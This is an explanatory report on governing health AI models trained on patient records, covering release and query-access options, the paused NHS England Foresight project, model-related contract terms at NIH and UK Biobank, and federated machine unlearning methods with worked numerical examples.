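Releasing the weights is the most useful choice for the developer, who can then run the model anywhere and keep improving it. It also helps science because, as Smith and colleagues point out, other researchers can't fully reproduce a result without access to the model behind it. But release is the riskiest choice for the custodian, and the checks beforehand are its last chance to find a problem.

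A custodian can keep control of a model by answering queries to it instead of releasing it. Foresight, the English model trained on health records, stayed inside its secure environment. Such a model can still leak information about its training data, because the LiRA attack needs only the model's outputs. The custodian can make this harder by returning a diagnosis without the exact probability, or by blocking anyone who asks thousands of questions about slightly different patients. If researchers publish a new attack, the custodian can test it on the model that week and suspend the service if the attack works.

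The arrangement also creates new work, because the custodian has to run a reliable service, possibly for years, and another hospital that wants a prediction has to send in its patient's details. Under the European rules, the answers would probably need review before they left. European permits last at most 10 years, with one possible extension of up to 10 more, and the environment must delete the health data within six months of the permit's expiry. If the weights count as personal health data, the model might have to be deleted too.

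Publishing only the findings is the easiest option to check, because the results are mostly tables and statistics that output checkers already understand. Brinkmann and colleagues don't require differential privacy if the model and its predictions for individuals stay inside and the developer uses them only to produce aggregated results. This option suits a researcher who wants to know which symptoms predict a disease, but it's of little use to a company that wants to sell a diagnostic tool or to patients who might benefit from one.

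### A model can pass and still be dangerous

All of these checks concern only disclosure, as does the question about safe outputs in the Five Safes. A model that classified every patient as cancer-free would pass the checks easily, although it would miss every tumour.

Real models fail less obviously, but privacy and quality are still separate matters. In Preen and Smith's experiments, a model's accuracy on new patients was a poor predictor of its vulnerability to attack. A reviewer who finds that a model protects its patients' privacy has learned almost nothing about whether it works, and a highly accurate model may still reveal information about patients.

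Protecting privacy can make a model worse for some patients. If the custodian requires at least 20 patients in every leaf, a decision tree can't have a separate leaf for the eight patients with a rare condition. It has to group them with others, whose treatment may not suit them. The noise that differential privacy adds can also hide the pattern in these patients' data, because there are so few of them.

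Brinkmann and colleagues recommend that the documents for an export include the model's validation and test results, so the person checking outputs may see evidence that the model performs poorly. But the European rule requires the access body to prevent personal data from leaving, and it sets no minimum for sensitivity or for performance in younger women. To stop an inaccurate model, an access body would need another legal ground, such as a condition in the permit.

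A hospital that runs its own environment outside the European permit system has more freedom. It can make its acceptance test part of the exit check and refuse any model that misses too many cancers, as long as it announced the test before training or kept the right to refuse for any reason. This gives the hospital some power over the model's behaviour at release, but a developer who changes the model a month later doesn't have to bring it back for another test unless a contract requires it.

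## The Foresight model in England

In June 2025, NHS England paused work on Foresight, an AI model that researchers had trained on the health records of about 57 million people. It could enforce the pause because the records, the computers and the model were all inside its own secure research environment. The project was still on hold in autumn 2026. But the family doctors whose objection led to the pause had not known about the project, and the researchers had already trained several versions of the model before the pause.

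### What the researchers built

*Foresight* (2022) describes a first version of the model, which used doctors' free-text notes from King's College Hospital in London and from South London and Maudsley, a large mental health trust, along with public records from American critical care units. Software picked out the medical concepts in the notes, and the model learned to predict what would happen to a patient next.

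Researchers at King's College London and University College London (UCL) then built a national version inside NHS England's environment. It follows the design of the language model Llama 2 but works with medical events instead of words. *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by the team, describes a vocabulary of about 40,000 diagnoses, operations, medicines and other events. The model reads a patient's history in order and gives each possible next event a probability. After a diagnosis of diabetes and an emergency visit for chest pain, for example, it might give a heart attack a probability of 4%. It can then add a predicted event to the history and predict again. One way to estimate a patient's risk of hospital admission within a year is to generate 100 possible futures and count how many include an admission in that time.

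The training data came from eight NHS datasets and held 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023, according to New Scientist figures that LADbible repeated. That is about 175 events per person. The team's poster instead gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events, while *The Adolescent Health Study*, a hostile post by the campaign group medConfidential, gives 55 million patients. ZME Science reported that the researchers wanted to see whether records from 2018 to 2022 could predict more than 1,000 conditions, and that they could check the predictions against what then happened to the patients.

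In an announcement from NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre in south London, Chris Tomlinson of UCL, one of the project's leaders, argued for using the whole country's records. Tomlinson said that a model can benefit all patients only if it was trained on data from all kinds of patients, and that research often leaves out minority groups and people with rare diseases. A national data set also has enough cases to test a model on small groups.

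To train the model, the team set up the first cluster of multiple GPUs in NHS England's environment, with support from Amazon's cloud business and the data company Databricks. NHS England therefore relied on outside suppliers for the computing. According to the team's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), these partners could not see the data or the model and had no influence over the research questions. The model and its predictions were to stay inside the environment. The British Heart Foundation, a charity whose data centre arranged the researchers' access, announced that the model and the data would remain under strict NHS control.

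### Approval under an older agreement

Some of the records came from family doctors (GPs), through a collection that the NHS set up in 2020 for work on Covid-19 only. The collection held the full coded history of every patient in England, except those who had registered an opt-out for their GP data. The campaign group medConfidential describes it in *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint dated 6 July.

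NHS England let a consortium of researchers use these records under an agreement that covered 49 linked datasets for research on Covid-19 and heart disease. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre brought the consortium together. Despite its name, the centre is legally part of Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that describes itself as the national institute for health data science.

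NHS England normally takes advice before it gives a project access to such data. Its independent Advisory Group for Data reviews applications. For GP records, NHS England also consults a Profession Advisory Group, which includes members from the British Medical Association (BMA, the doctors' trade union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP, the GPs' professional body).

Projects within the consortium had a shorter approval process. Researchers applied to HDR UK's own Approvals and Oversight Board, which could approve a project, with or without conditions, or refuse it. This took about a month on average. By medConfidential's count, more than 100 other projects went ahead without review by NHS England's advisory group. HDR UK describes its approval process as rigorous, and members of the public helped to review and approve projects, including Foresight.

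NHS England told Digital Health News, in *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), that the Profession Advisory Group had reviewed the data sharing agreement. medConfidential found no review of the model in either advisory group's minutes. Both accounts can be true. According to minutes from February 2024, quoted by medConfidential, the GPs' representatives discussed the agreement on 24 June 2020 and 28 July 2021. Work on Foresight started in 2023, so the representatives had reviewed a programme of Covid research about two years before anyone began training the model under it.

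A custodian that approves a broad programme can easily lose track of what researchers later do within it. Foresight's technical control over the data worked as intended, since only approved researchers entered the environment. The weakness was in the approval of each new use, which NHS England had left largely to HDR UK.

### The objection and the pause

The universities announced the project on 7 May 2025. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) described it as a pilot that might find chances to treat people earlier and save lives. Two cabinet ministers supported it in quotes for the press release. The Advisory Group for Data met eight days later, and its minutes describe the project as "novel", according to medConfidential.

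The joint committee on GP computing of the BMA and the RCGP learned only then that a model was using the pandemic records. It asked NHS England to stop processing the data as a precaution and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. David Wrigley of the BMA said in Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* that it was unclear whether the correct processes had been followed. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, stressed in a statement (RCGP, 2025) that GPs are the data controllers for their patients' records. Hawthorne wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data beyond its agreed scope.

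Both complained that the project might have exceeded its purpose and that nobody had asked them. Neither criticised the model's predictions, and nobody outside the environment had seen any evidence on which to judge them.

NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review. It also defended the arrangement, telling Digital Health News that approved researchers had done the work inside an environment closed to outsiders, and that results could leave only after staff had checked them. This addressed concerns about leaks well, but the doctors were mainly asking who had given permission.

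medConfidential's complaint summarises what happened at the advisory group in the following days. The minutes of 5 June confirm two separate decisions: NHS England had suspended Foresight during the investigation, and it had ended HDR UK's power to approve new projects. From then on, those projects had to go through the normal process. On 12 June the group looked at all the pending projects that HDR UK's board had already approved, and declined to support most of them.

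This is fairly strong evidence that HDR UK's board had applied a looser test, because both bodies judged the same projects. It doesn't show how the group would have judged Foresight, which was not among them. HDR UK later revised the pending applications, and most needed improvement before they met the required standard. The group still advised NHS England to check carefully any future changes to eight of the projects. It also wanted project applications to disclose any plan to create a model. If NHS England had enforced such a rule in 2023, the GPs' representatives could have objected before training began.

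### Whether Foresight was Covid research

Tomlinson told The Independent that the team was trying to predict Covid-19 outcomes, which might help in the next pandemic. It was also testing whether the model could predict other things, such as a patient's risk of dying within a year and the onset of more than 1,000 conditions. In its case study, NHS England says Foresight should help people predict health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic".

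This could reasonably count as Covid research. The pandemic affected people who never caught the virus, for instance by delaying their operations, so a study of its effects has to cover many diseases. In their later preprint, the researchers describe their targets as "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes", but almost any illness after 2020 could be an indirect outcome. If an indirect link is enough, a promise to use the records only for Covid-19 excludes very little. The benefits in the announcement were also general, such as preventing disease and helping the NHS to plan.

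medConfidential accuses the project's promoters of barely mentioning the Covid restriction until the doctors objected, and of then editing their web pages. The Independent had already reported the restriction in May, however, so the promoters had not kept it secret.

Foresight's purpose also affects whether patients could opt out. England has a national opt-out for people who don't want their confidential records used for research and planning. NHS England did not apply it to pandemic work, and medConfidential accepts that this was legitimate. If Foresight was not pandemic work, that justification does not cover it. But the model had already been trained on the records, and removing one person's influence from trained weights is much harder than deleting their records from a dataset.

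### What the regulator decided

The BMA complained to the ICO, and medConfidential briefed the regulator during its investigation. One question was whether the project had used personal data. NHS England had replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code, but left each person's medical events linked. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three children. The dates of the births are almost certainly unique to her, so anyone who knows them could find the rest of her history. According to medConfidential, the ICO, HDR UK and the researchers all now agree that the records were still personal data.

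The other question was who had been in charge. medConfidential reports that HDR UK told the ICO it had made no decisions about access. The ICO concluded that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, which removed the basis of the complaint. In the same post, medConfidential says the ICO found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules. Both findings could be true, since breaking an organisation's own procedures does not always break data protection law. medConfidential believes that the investigation report is not public. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it.

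medConfidential disputes the finding about HDR UK. It points out that the preprint tells anyone who wants the data to contact HDR UK's data centre first, and credits one of the authors with coordinating approvals. Those details could describe purely administrative work. The approvals board is better evidence for medConfidential's view, because it decided which projects went ahead.

If the ICO was right, NHS England was legally responsible for a use of GP records that it had not sent to its own advisers. It was also the only body that could shut the project down, so the doctors objecting to its actions had to appeal to it directly.

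### A preprint without results

The researchers published their preprint in August 2026. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, they write that before the pause they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training data. They had also generated predictions and calculated overall performance measures. They had not yet asked NHS England to check those results for release, so the results stayed in the secure environment with the model.

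medConfidential argues that the preprint therefore contains no evidence of success, and asks what the glowing claims of May 2025 were based on. In its view, the team must either produce checked results, admit that it had none to support the press release, or admit that it got round the checks. There is a less damaging explanation. Researchers inside the environment could see how the model was doing without taking anything out, and the press release mostly described what it might do one day. That explanation fits less well with NHS England's case study, which states that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". Nobody outside can check such a statement until some results leave.

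medConfidential also noticed that the preprint's list of datasets leaves out the NHS's best data on ethnicity, although the researchers emphasise how well the model represents the population. The group suspects that they either did without the better data or failed to list it. The omission alone can't show which, and not using a dataset is no offence. But medConfidential also says that HDR UK set no internal limits on which project could use which data. If so, the approval documents would not settle the matter, and NHS England would have to investigate what the team actually used.

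The pause stopped testing as well as development. There are still no public figures on how accurate Foresight is, whether it works equally well for minority groups, or how much it reveals about individual patients. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at the University of Oxford, told New Scientist that protecting privacy in powerful generative models is "an open, unsolved scientific problem". NHS England is well placed to study that problem with Foresight because it holds both the model and the records. It could give independent testers access without restarting the project or releasing the weights.

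### What the pause depended on

In July 2025, medConfidential, a severe critic of the project, understood that the model was in a "locked folder" inside the environment and accepted that NHS England still had active control of it. Because there were no copies outside the environment, NHS England could stop the work by closing off access to it.

Although the GPs are data controllers, they could not see into the environment, suspend a job or lock a folder. They got a pause because NHS England agreed to one, after public criticism from two organisations whose cooperation it needs. If NHS England had refused, the GPs would have had to rely on the regulator or the courts, and the researchers could have continued in the meantime.

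A pause also leaves the model intact, so whoever controls the environment can restart it. The rules that made the project controversial have already changed. medConfidential reports that in 2026 a government Direction, a formal legal instruction to the NHS, authorised wider use of the pandemic GP records. It is unclear whether this covers a model like Foresight. medConfidential says that HDR UK has applied to move its processing of patient data to a smaller secure environment in Wales. If NHS England agreed and the model moved too, the power to stop it would pass at least partly to whoever runs that environment.

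In the summer of 2026, NHS England's case study still described the project as paused. According to medConfidential's latest account, nobody has submitted Foresight to the advisory group for approval.

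## Contracts that cover the model as well as the data

Once a developer has taken a model out of a secure research environment, the custodian can no longer control access to it, but a contract can still limit what the developer does with it. The contract has to cover the model explicitly, because a promise to protect and delete "the data" may not apply to the weights. The weights can be sensitive too. UK Biobank's oversight committee warned in June 2026 of a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them.

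UK Biobank and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, have public terms that cover trained models. Both spent years letting approved researchers download data, so they relied on contracts long before AI models became a concern. A hospital could attach similar clauses when it lets someone export a model.

### Treating the model as data

NIH keeps human genomic data in repositories that only approved researchers can use. A lead researcher and their institution must first accept the NIH Data Use Certification Agreement. It covers the original data and "Data Derivatives", which include anything NIH explicitly designates as one. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), an NIH notice released on 28 March, applied this term to generative AI models that researchers develop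 with the data, including their parameters (weights).

That definition brought models under every clause that mentions derivatives. Researchers can't sell a model or give it to anyone NIH hasn't approved. They must store it securely and destroy it when the project closes.

The notice covers only generative models, which produce new data resembling what they learned from. A model that sorts tumours into types isn't generative, but its weights might still count as data derived from the genomes. A hospital could avoid this doubt by naming every trained model, and any versions saved during training, in its contract.

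UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* gives researchers ownership of both a model's design and its parameters, but requires them to return any parameters derived from participants' data. UK Biobank can then offer these to other approved researchers. Unlike NIH, which wants the model destroyed, UK Biobank receives a copy that it could test against participants' records long after the developer has finished.

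Vague definitions can leave the custodian's rights uncertain. The April 2025 terms of the British health study Our Future Health (2025) separate "Results Data", which researchers must eventually add to the study's resource, from "Findings". Findings include data "derived from any analysis" but exclude Results Data, and the definition doesn't mention models. The study and a developer could therefore disagree about which category a model's weights belong to, and so about whether the study gets a copy.

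### Use, transfer and fine-tuning

A field-of-use clause lists the purposes for which a developer may use the model. NIH allows research only within the project it approved, and a new use needs a new application. Researchers who trained a model to predict diabetes from genomes would probably have to apply again to use it for dementia.

UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2021), its standard contract with research institutions, likewise limits use of the data to the approved project. But this limit doesn't automatically apply to a model trained on the data. UK Biobank's AI terms let researchers supply a trained model to others on terms "they see reasonably fit", as long as it doesn't expose participants' records. A company could therefore use the model for a purpose that UK Biobank never reviewed, unless the researchers' own licence forbids it.

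NIH lets researchers share a model only with collaborators it has also approved. UK Biobank instead restricts transfers according to what the model can do. Researchers may not release a model that can retrieve participants' records, generate equivalent records (real or synthetic), or otherwise give its user something comparable to the records. NIH's rule is easier to apply, because checking a list of names takes far less skill than attacking a model to see whether it leaks records. UK Biobank also leaves the judgement to the researchers, who are most likely to want the model released.

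Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on new data, is harder to control. After six months of fine-tuning, a developer could argue that the result is a new model outside the contract. Neither NIH's notice nor UK Biobank's AI terms settles that question. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, which cover a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA, forbid recipients from modifying or passing on the weights unless the terms expressly allow it.

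Those are a developer's terms, but a hospital could use similar wording to require its permission for each new version of the model. The contract would also have to cover distillation, in which a developer trains a second model to imitate the first one's answers without copying its weights.

### Audits, incidents, deletion and remedies

An audit clause lets the custodian check whether the developer has kept its other promises. UK Biobank's contract allows it to audit whether institutions have deleted the data. NIH requires researchers to submit a yearly progress report listing any violations and to support its investigations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, advised NIH to monitor researchers' compliance "proactively and comprehensively", and NIH (2025) cited this advice in a draft policy published in December. The advice suggests that NIH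 had been relying heavily on researchers to report themselves.

Researchers must tell NIH about any unauthorised sharing, security breach or accidental release within 24 hours of identifying it, and send a detailed report within three business days. These duties suit stolen files better than newly discovered weaknesses in a model, because the developer may not have had a security breach when an outsider publishes an attack that recovers patients' records from similar models. A hospital's contract could also require the developer to report such attacks and help test the model against them.

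When a project closes, NIH requires researchers to destroy the data and its derivatives on their own machines and in the cloud. Unlike a regulator's order to delete a model, this requirement applies even if nobody has broken the law. An institution may keep encrypted copies of the minimum data it needs to meet retention rules or support published results. But NIH's notice forbids researchers to keep a generative model after the project closes, and it doesn't mention this exception. To keep using the model, they have to renew the project every year.

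NIH can end the agreement at any time for any reason, and if a researcher breaks the rules, it can suspend their access to all its controlled data. But no party promises to indemnify another. The threat of losing access therefore works best against researchers who want more data from NIH, and a developer with a finished model may not want more.

A hospital could demand stronger remedies. It might struggle to prove how much a leaked model had cost it, so the contract could set the compensation in advance. The contract could also confirm the hospital's right to ask a court to stop the developer from using the model.

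### NIH's temporary pause

NIH intended its rule on models to be temporary and called it a pause in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), issued on 30 May. It asked for advice on how generative models might leak genomic data and how developers could prevent this. NIH accepted comments until 16 July and planned to use them to write guidance on keeping and sharing models safely.

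The December 2025 draft policy did not include that guidance. It proposed access controls for many kinds of human data, including genomes, health records and head scans, but proposed nothing on generative models.

NIH came closest with a proposal on imputation servers, which fill gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing it with a panel of other people's genomes. On one existing server, users upload genetic data, receive encrypted results, and rely on the server to delete the data after seven days. NIH suggested letting approved researchers run their own servers if they protected the panel against attacks and if NIH or another federal agency funded or operated the server. NIH could apply the same idea to generative models by keeping a model in a protected place and letting researchers send it queries.

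NIH's *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments* lists the responses to both consultations, but NIH does not appear to have issued a final rule on models by late November 2026. If it has not, its temporary pause has lasted 20 months.

The pause makes research harder to reproduce, because nobody can rerun a deleted model. Another approved team could train a new model on the same genomes, but it would have to pay for the training again, and random choices in the process would probably make the new model slightly different.

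Researchers raised related objections in the 2026 consultation, but to the draft policy rather than the pause. AMIA (2026), an American association for health informatics, asked NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments and opposed rigid security standards that would burden institutions with few resources. The AAMC, which represents American medical colleges, warned that the draft would place a "tremendous burden" on institutions and researchers and hamper research. It wanted the rules to depend more on risk.

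NIH's existing agreement offers a partial answer, because it lets NIH tell researchers to transfer derivatives to one of its controlled repositories before a project closes. If NIH did this with models, other approved researchers could check the results without the weights becoming public. Someone would still have to pay to store and run the models.

### The release of Delphi-2M

Delphi-2M shows how a model can be shared with other scientists while staying under UK Biobank's contractual control. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory developed the model, and *Nature* published the study in 2025. heise online's *Study* puts its size at two million parameters, tiny compared with current language models. It was trained on the records of about 400,000 UK Biobank participants. Given a person's past diagnoses, it estimates their risk of more than 1,000 conditions and can simulate their future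 medical history, according to The Decoder's *Delphi-2M predicts disease risks for over 1000 conditions using health records*.

The developers published their code but not the trained weights. Researchers who want the weights must apply through UK Biobank's data access procedures. Diagnostics World (2025) reported that this was to protect privacy, although Fitzgerald, one of the authors, found it "difficult to imagine" that anyone could identify a participant.

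UK Biobank's AI terms would explain this arrangement. A model that simulates medical histories might generate the synthetic equivalent of participants' records. If so, the terms would bar its developers from giving it to outsiders. The developers would still have to return the model's parameters to UK Biobank, which could offer them to approved researchers.

The arrangement gives UK Biobank a direct contract with the institution of every researcher who gets the weights this way. It also lets other scientists check the model, which NIH's deletion rule makes difficult. But it makes their work depend on UK Biobank's systems. If the weights are available only through its platform, no new researchers could have obtained them after the platform closed in April 2026.

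Other developers have used UK Biobank's contract more loosely. A page for *BrainSegFounder* on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, lists the Material Transfer Agreement as the licence for weights derived from UK Biobank's brain scans. These models mark out structures in a scan, so they may well pass UK Biobank's test for release. But the agreement is a contract between UK Biobank and a research institution, and listing it as a licence probably doesn't make someone who downloads the weights a party to it.

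### Who can sue and how they would know

Generally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. NIH's agreement is between NIH, the lead researcher and the researcher's institution, so a hospital that supplied genomes to an NIH repository is not a party. If a researcher publishes a model in breach of the agreement, the hospital can complain to NIH but would probably struggle to sue under the contract. Patients are in the same position, although privacy law may give them separate claims.

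UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2023) is between UK Biobank and the research institution. The lead researcher signs only to confirm that they have "read and understood" it. The institution is responsible for its own researchers but not for collaborators elsewhere, whose institutions sign separate agreements.

A hospital that wants to enforce the terms should therefore itself sign the contract with the developer, but it may not be able to write its own terms. London SDE (2026), a secure environment for health data, added a clause on proprietary rights in data to its contract in August 2025, then replaced that contract with national terms in April 2026.

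A right to sue is of little use if nobody notices the breach. In April 2026, UK Biobank learned from an anonymous tip-off that its data was for sale, in listings its own monitoring had missed. Once it had samples, it could trace them to particular projects by checking them against its internal records. In one case, a screenshot showing some of the coded identifiers was enough.

A model's weights contain no such identifiers. If a company secretly built a product on a hospital's model, the hospital might see only the product's answers, and these would rarely prove which model produced them. A developer can watermark a model by training it to give unusual answers to a few secret questions, but later fine-tuning may remove the watermark.

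Custodians also struggle to check that developers have deleted what they promised to delete. The UK Biobank committee counted about 700 institutions whose contracts had expired but who had not confirmed deleting the data. Even a confirmation is only a statement by the institution. An auditor who searches the institution's servers can't prove that nobody kept a copy of a model, because many models fit on a memory stick.

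### Third parties and borders

Suppose a hospital releases a model to a developer under a contract that forbids passing it on, and one of the developer's employees leaks the model to a foreign company. The hospital can sue the developer if the contract makes the developer responsible for its staff. But the hospital can't enforce the contract against the foreign company, which never agreed to it.

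A custodian can at least make every authorised recipient accept its terms. UK Biobank does this by approving each institution. An online form is quicker. According to Google DeepMind's *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face*, anyone who wants the AlphaGenome files must log in and accept the conditions, and the site processes requests immediately. This process may create a contract with each recipient, but it leaves no time for serious vetting. Neither method binds someone who gets a leaked copy.

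The hospital could act against that person only under general laws, such as those on trade secrets, confidential information or personal data. After the UK Biobank listings appeared, the ICO's criminal investigators asked whether a third party had committed an offence under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers unlawfully obtaining or disclosing personal data.

Data protection law helps with a leaked model only if the model's weights contain personal data. A model that passed a strict privacy check before release should contain none, so protecting patients well also leaves the hospital less able to use this law to recover the model.

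Enforcement is also harder across borders. UK Biobank hired a Chinese law firm to send takedown notices, and Alibaba, which owns the marketplace, removed the listings with support from the British and Chinese governments. A single hospital with a leaked model could hardly count on the same government support.

UK Biobank also banned the institutions involved from using its data. But much of what it knows about the breach comes from those institutions, and it can't independently verify their accounts. It could take a foreign institution to court, but a judgment in one country can be slow and expensive to enforce in another. NIH avoids some of these disputes by refusing access to institutions in certain countries.

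### Clauses about how the model behaves

Most of these clauses protect confidentiality. They could help a custodian act against a developer who leaked a patient's record, but not against one whose model misses cancers in younger women.

NIH's agreement has the closest thing to a binding clause on model behaviour. Researchers who learn that their work has significant potential to harm participants, their families or the groups they belong to must tell NIH within 24 hours, and NIH can then end the project. The clause might apply if a model gave much worse predictions for one ethnic group. But it covers only harm that researchers learn of, and it doesn't require them to test for harm.

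NIH could also end a project for any reason, including dislike of the model's behaviour. The researchers would then presumably have to destroy the model. NIH therefore has broad power over these models, but mainly because it has barred them from ordinary use.

UK Biobank "strongly encourages" researchers to follow general standards on safety, fairness, transparency, accountability and redress. That wording gives UK Biobank little basis to demand that a developer fix a model. Neither its AI terms nor NIH's agreement sets a minimum accuracy or requires separate tests for different groups of patients.

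A hospital could write such a clause by making its own acceptance test a condition of sale, with a separate pass mark for younger women if it has enough cases. The developer would have to submit each new version before selling it and withdraw any version that failed. The hospital would have to replace the test cases from time to time, because a developer who saw many results could gradually adjust the model to suit those cases.

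The hospital could check compliance with this clause more easily than it could detect a leak, because it would have each version and its test results. It would still need to confirm that the developer sold the same version submitted to the hospital, for instance by comparing file hashes. The clause would bind only the developer who signed it, so a company that bought the model would have no duty to submit later versions unless it had agreed to the same terms.

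## Removing data after a model has been trained

A contract can require a developer to delete a whole model. More often, custodians want to remove some of the data behind a model but keep the model working, which is called unlearning. A patient may withdraw and want one record removed, or a hospital may leave a federation and want all its records removed. A custodian may also want the model to stop doing something it has learned, such as repeating passages from patients' notes.

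Developers can reliably remove a patient's or a hospital's data from a model if they planned for it before training. Otherwise, they usually have to choose between retraining the model and using a quicker method that may leave traces of the data. Removing data is often the wrong way to change how a model behaves.

### What counts as removal

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, set a strict standard, usually called exact unlearning: removing a record must give the same result as never having trained on it. Because training involves random choices, the definition compares the probabilities of the possible results. Let $A$ be the training method, $U$ the removal method, $u$ the record to remove and $D$ all the other records. Then for every set $O$ of possible models,

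$$P[U(A(D \cup \{u\}),\, u) \in O] = P[A(D) \in O]$$

Differential privacy doesn't meet this standard because, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, every record still contributes something, or the model would learn nothing.

### Why federated averaging makes removal hard

It might seem that the server could remove a hospital by subtracting its updates. This fails because the other hospitals' updates depended on them.

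Suppose two hospitals of equal size train a model with a single weight, which starts at 0. A value of 4 suits hospital A's patients, and a value of 0 suits hospital B's. In each round, a hospital moves the weight halfway from the value it receives to the value that suits its patients.

| Round | Starting value | A returns | B returns | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

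Hospital A then leaves. Its updates were +2 and +1.5, which added 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 to the average. Subtracting that from 1.5 gives −0.25, but the weight would have stayed at 0 if hospital A had never taken part. The error comes from hospital B, which lowered the weight in round 2 only because hospital A had raised it in round 1.

If a hospital trains from round 1 and leaves at round 50, it has shaped the starting weights for every update that the others computed from round 2 onwards. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) call this "forward coupling" in *Federated Unlearning*. When they rebuilt a model from the other sites' old updates alone, its accuracy was 40.8% on a standard test of sorting small images into ten categories, compared with 56.2% for a method that corrected those updates.

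### Training again from the start

The surest way to remove the data is to discard the model and train a new one without it. If the hospital joined late, the federation can go back to the weights it saved just before then. If the hospital took part from round 1, the only earlier version is the untrained model.

Retraining takes about as much work as the original training, and in a federation all the remaining hospitals have to take part again. Some may have since left, replaced their machines or deleted old records. A federation can reduce the work by collecting removal requests and retraining once for all of them, but patients then have to wait.

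Even perfect retraining can expose the removed data if someone still has the old model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attack that compares the predictions of the old and new models and uses the differences to reconstruct what the developer removed. In a test on a small language model trained on facts about invented authors, one measure of successful extraction was 12% with both models, 7% with the old model alone, and 0.5% with the new model alone.

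Removing data after training is awkward for a federation because every member received the old weights. A hospital that leaves should therefore ask the others to delete their copies, although it can't check that they have.

### A separate model for each hospital

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed for retraining by letting each record influence only one of several models. Their method, SISA, splits the training data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.

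Ten hospitals could serve as ten shards. If one patient withdraws, only that patient's hospital has to retrain its model. If a whole hospital withdraws, the developer drops that hospital's model from the vote and retrains nothing.

SISA also divides each shard into slices. A hospital might split its records into five slices, add them to training one at a time, and save the model before adding each one. To remove a patient's records from the fourth slice, it would restart from the version it saved after training on the first three.

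The savings shrink as requests accumulate. If $m$ patients withdraw and each is equally likely to come from any of the ten hospitals, the expected number of hospitals that have to retrain is

$$10\,(1 - 0.9^{m})$$

Removing one patient's data requires one hospital to retrain. Removing ten patients' data requires about 6.5 hospitals to retrain on average, and removing 30 patients' data requires about 9.6, which is nearly every hospital. This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard.

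In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletion requests on shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder image test, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points. A federation could likewise start from a model trained on public scans, as long as no hospital's own records went into that model.

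This approach has a drawback for hospitals, because each model learns from only one hospital's data. Voting recovers some of the accuracy lost by training separately, but ten models each trained on four cases of a rare disease may all be poor at recognising it.

### Approximate federated unlearning

Most research on federated unlearning is about how to get close to the retrained model with less computation than retraining takes. Liu and colleagues began this line of work with FedEraser, which corrects the remaining sites' old updates and reuses them.

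During training, the server stores every site's update from every second round. When a site leaves, the others start again from the original untrained model, but they do only about half the usual local training, and only for the stored rounds. Each short run shows in which direction the site would now move the weights. The server combines this new direction with the size of the old update:

$$\text{corrected update} = \lVert U_{\text{old}} \rVert \times \frac{U_{\text{new}}}{\lVert U_{\text{new}} \rVert}$$

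If a site's old update was (3, 4), which has length 5, and the short run now gives (0, 2), the corrected update is (0, 5).

FedEraser should be four times as fast as retraining because it uses half the rounds and half the local training in each. In tests with 20 sites and four data sets, it was 3.4 to 4.8 times as fast, and its model's accuracy on new data was on average within about 0.6 percentage points of the retrained model's. Membership inference also worked about as poorly against the FedEraser model as against the retrained one.

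FedEraser, however, requires the server to keep each hospital's separate updates for as long as any hospital might leave. This exposes the updates to gradient inversion and rules out secure aggregation. A hospital may therefore have to choose between protecting its updates during training and making its data easy to remove afterwards.

A different paper with the same short title, *Federated Unlearning* (2022), has the departing site reverse its own training. The other sites then repair the model in a few more rounds. The method reduced communication by a factor of 5 to 24 compared with retraining. It needs the departing site's cooperation and data, so it wouldn't suit a hospital that has already deleted the records or is in dispute with the developer.

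Later tests suggest that many of these approximate methods leave traces. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, scored each of a departing site's records by how much the model depended on having seen it:

$$\text{memorisation} = P[\text{original model is right}] - P[\text{retrained model is right}]$$

If the original model always classifies a scan correctly but only one in five retrained models does, the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the model has probably memorised that scan. If both kinds of model always classify it correctly, the score is 0, because the model could learn the same thing from other sites.

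Wei and colleagues then removed one of ten sites from a model that sorts small images into 100 kinds. The results below are for images divided evenly among the sites.

| Method | Accuracy on the departed site's most memorised 5% | Accuracy on all the departed site's data |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 23% | 81% |
| Six earlier approximate methods | 47% to 61% | 79% to 83% |
| Wei and colleagues' method | 31% | 81% |

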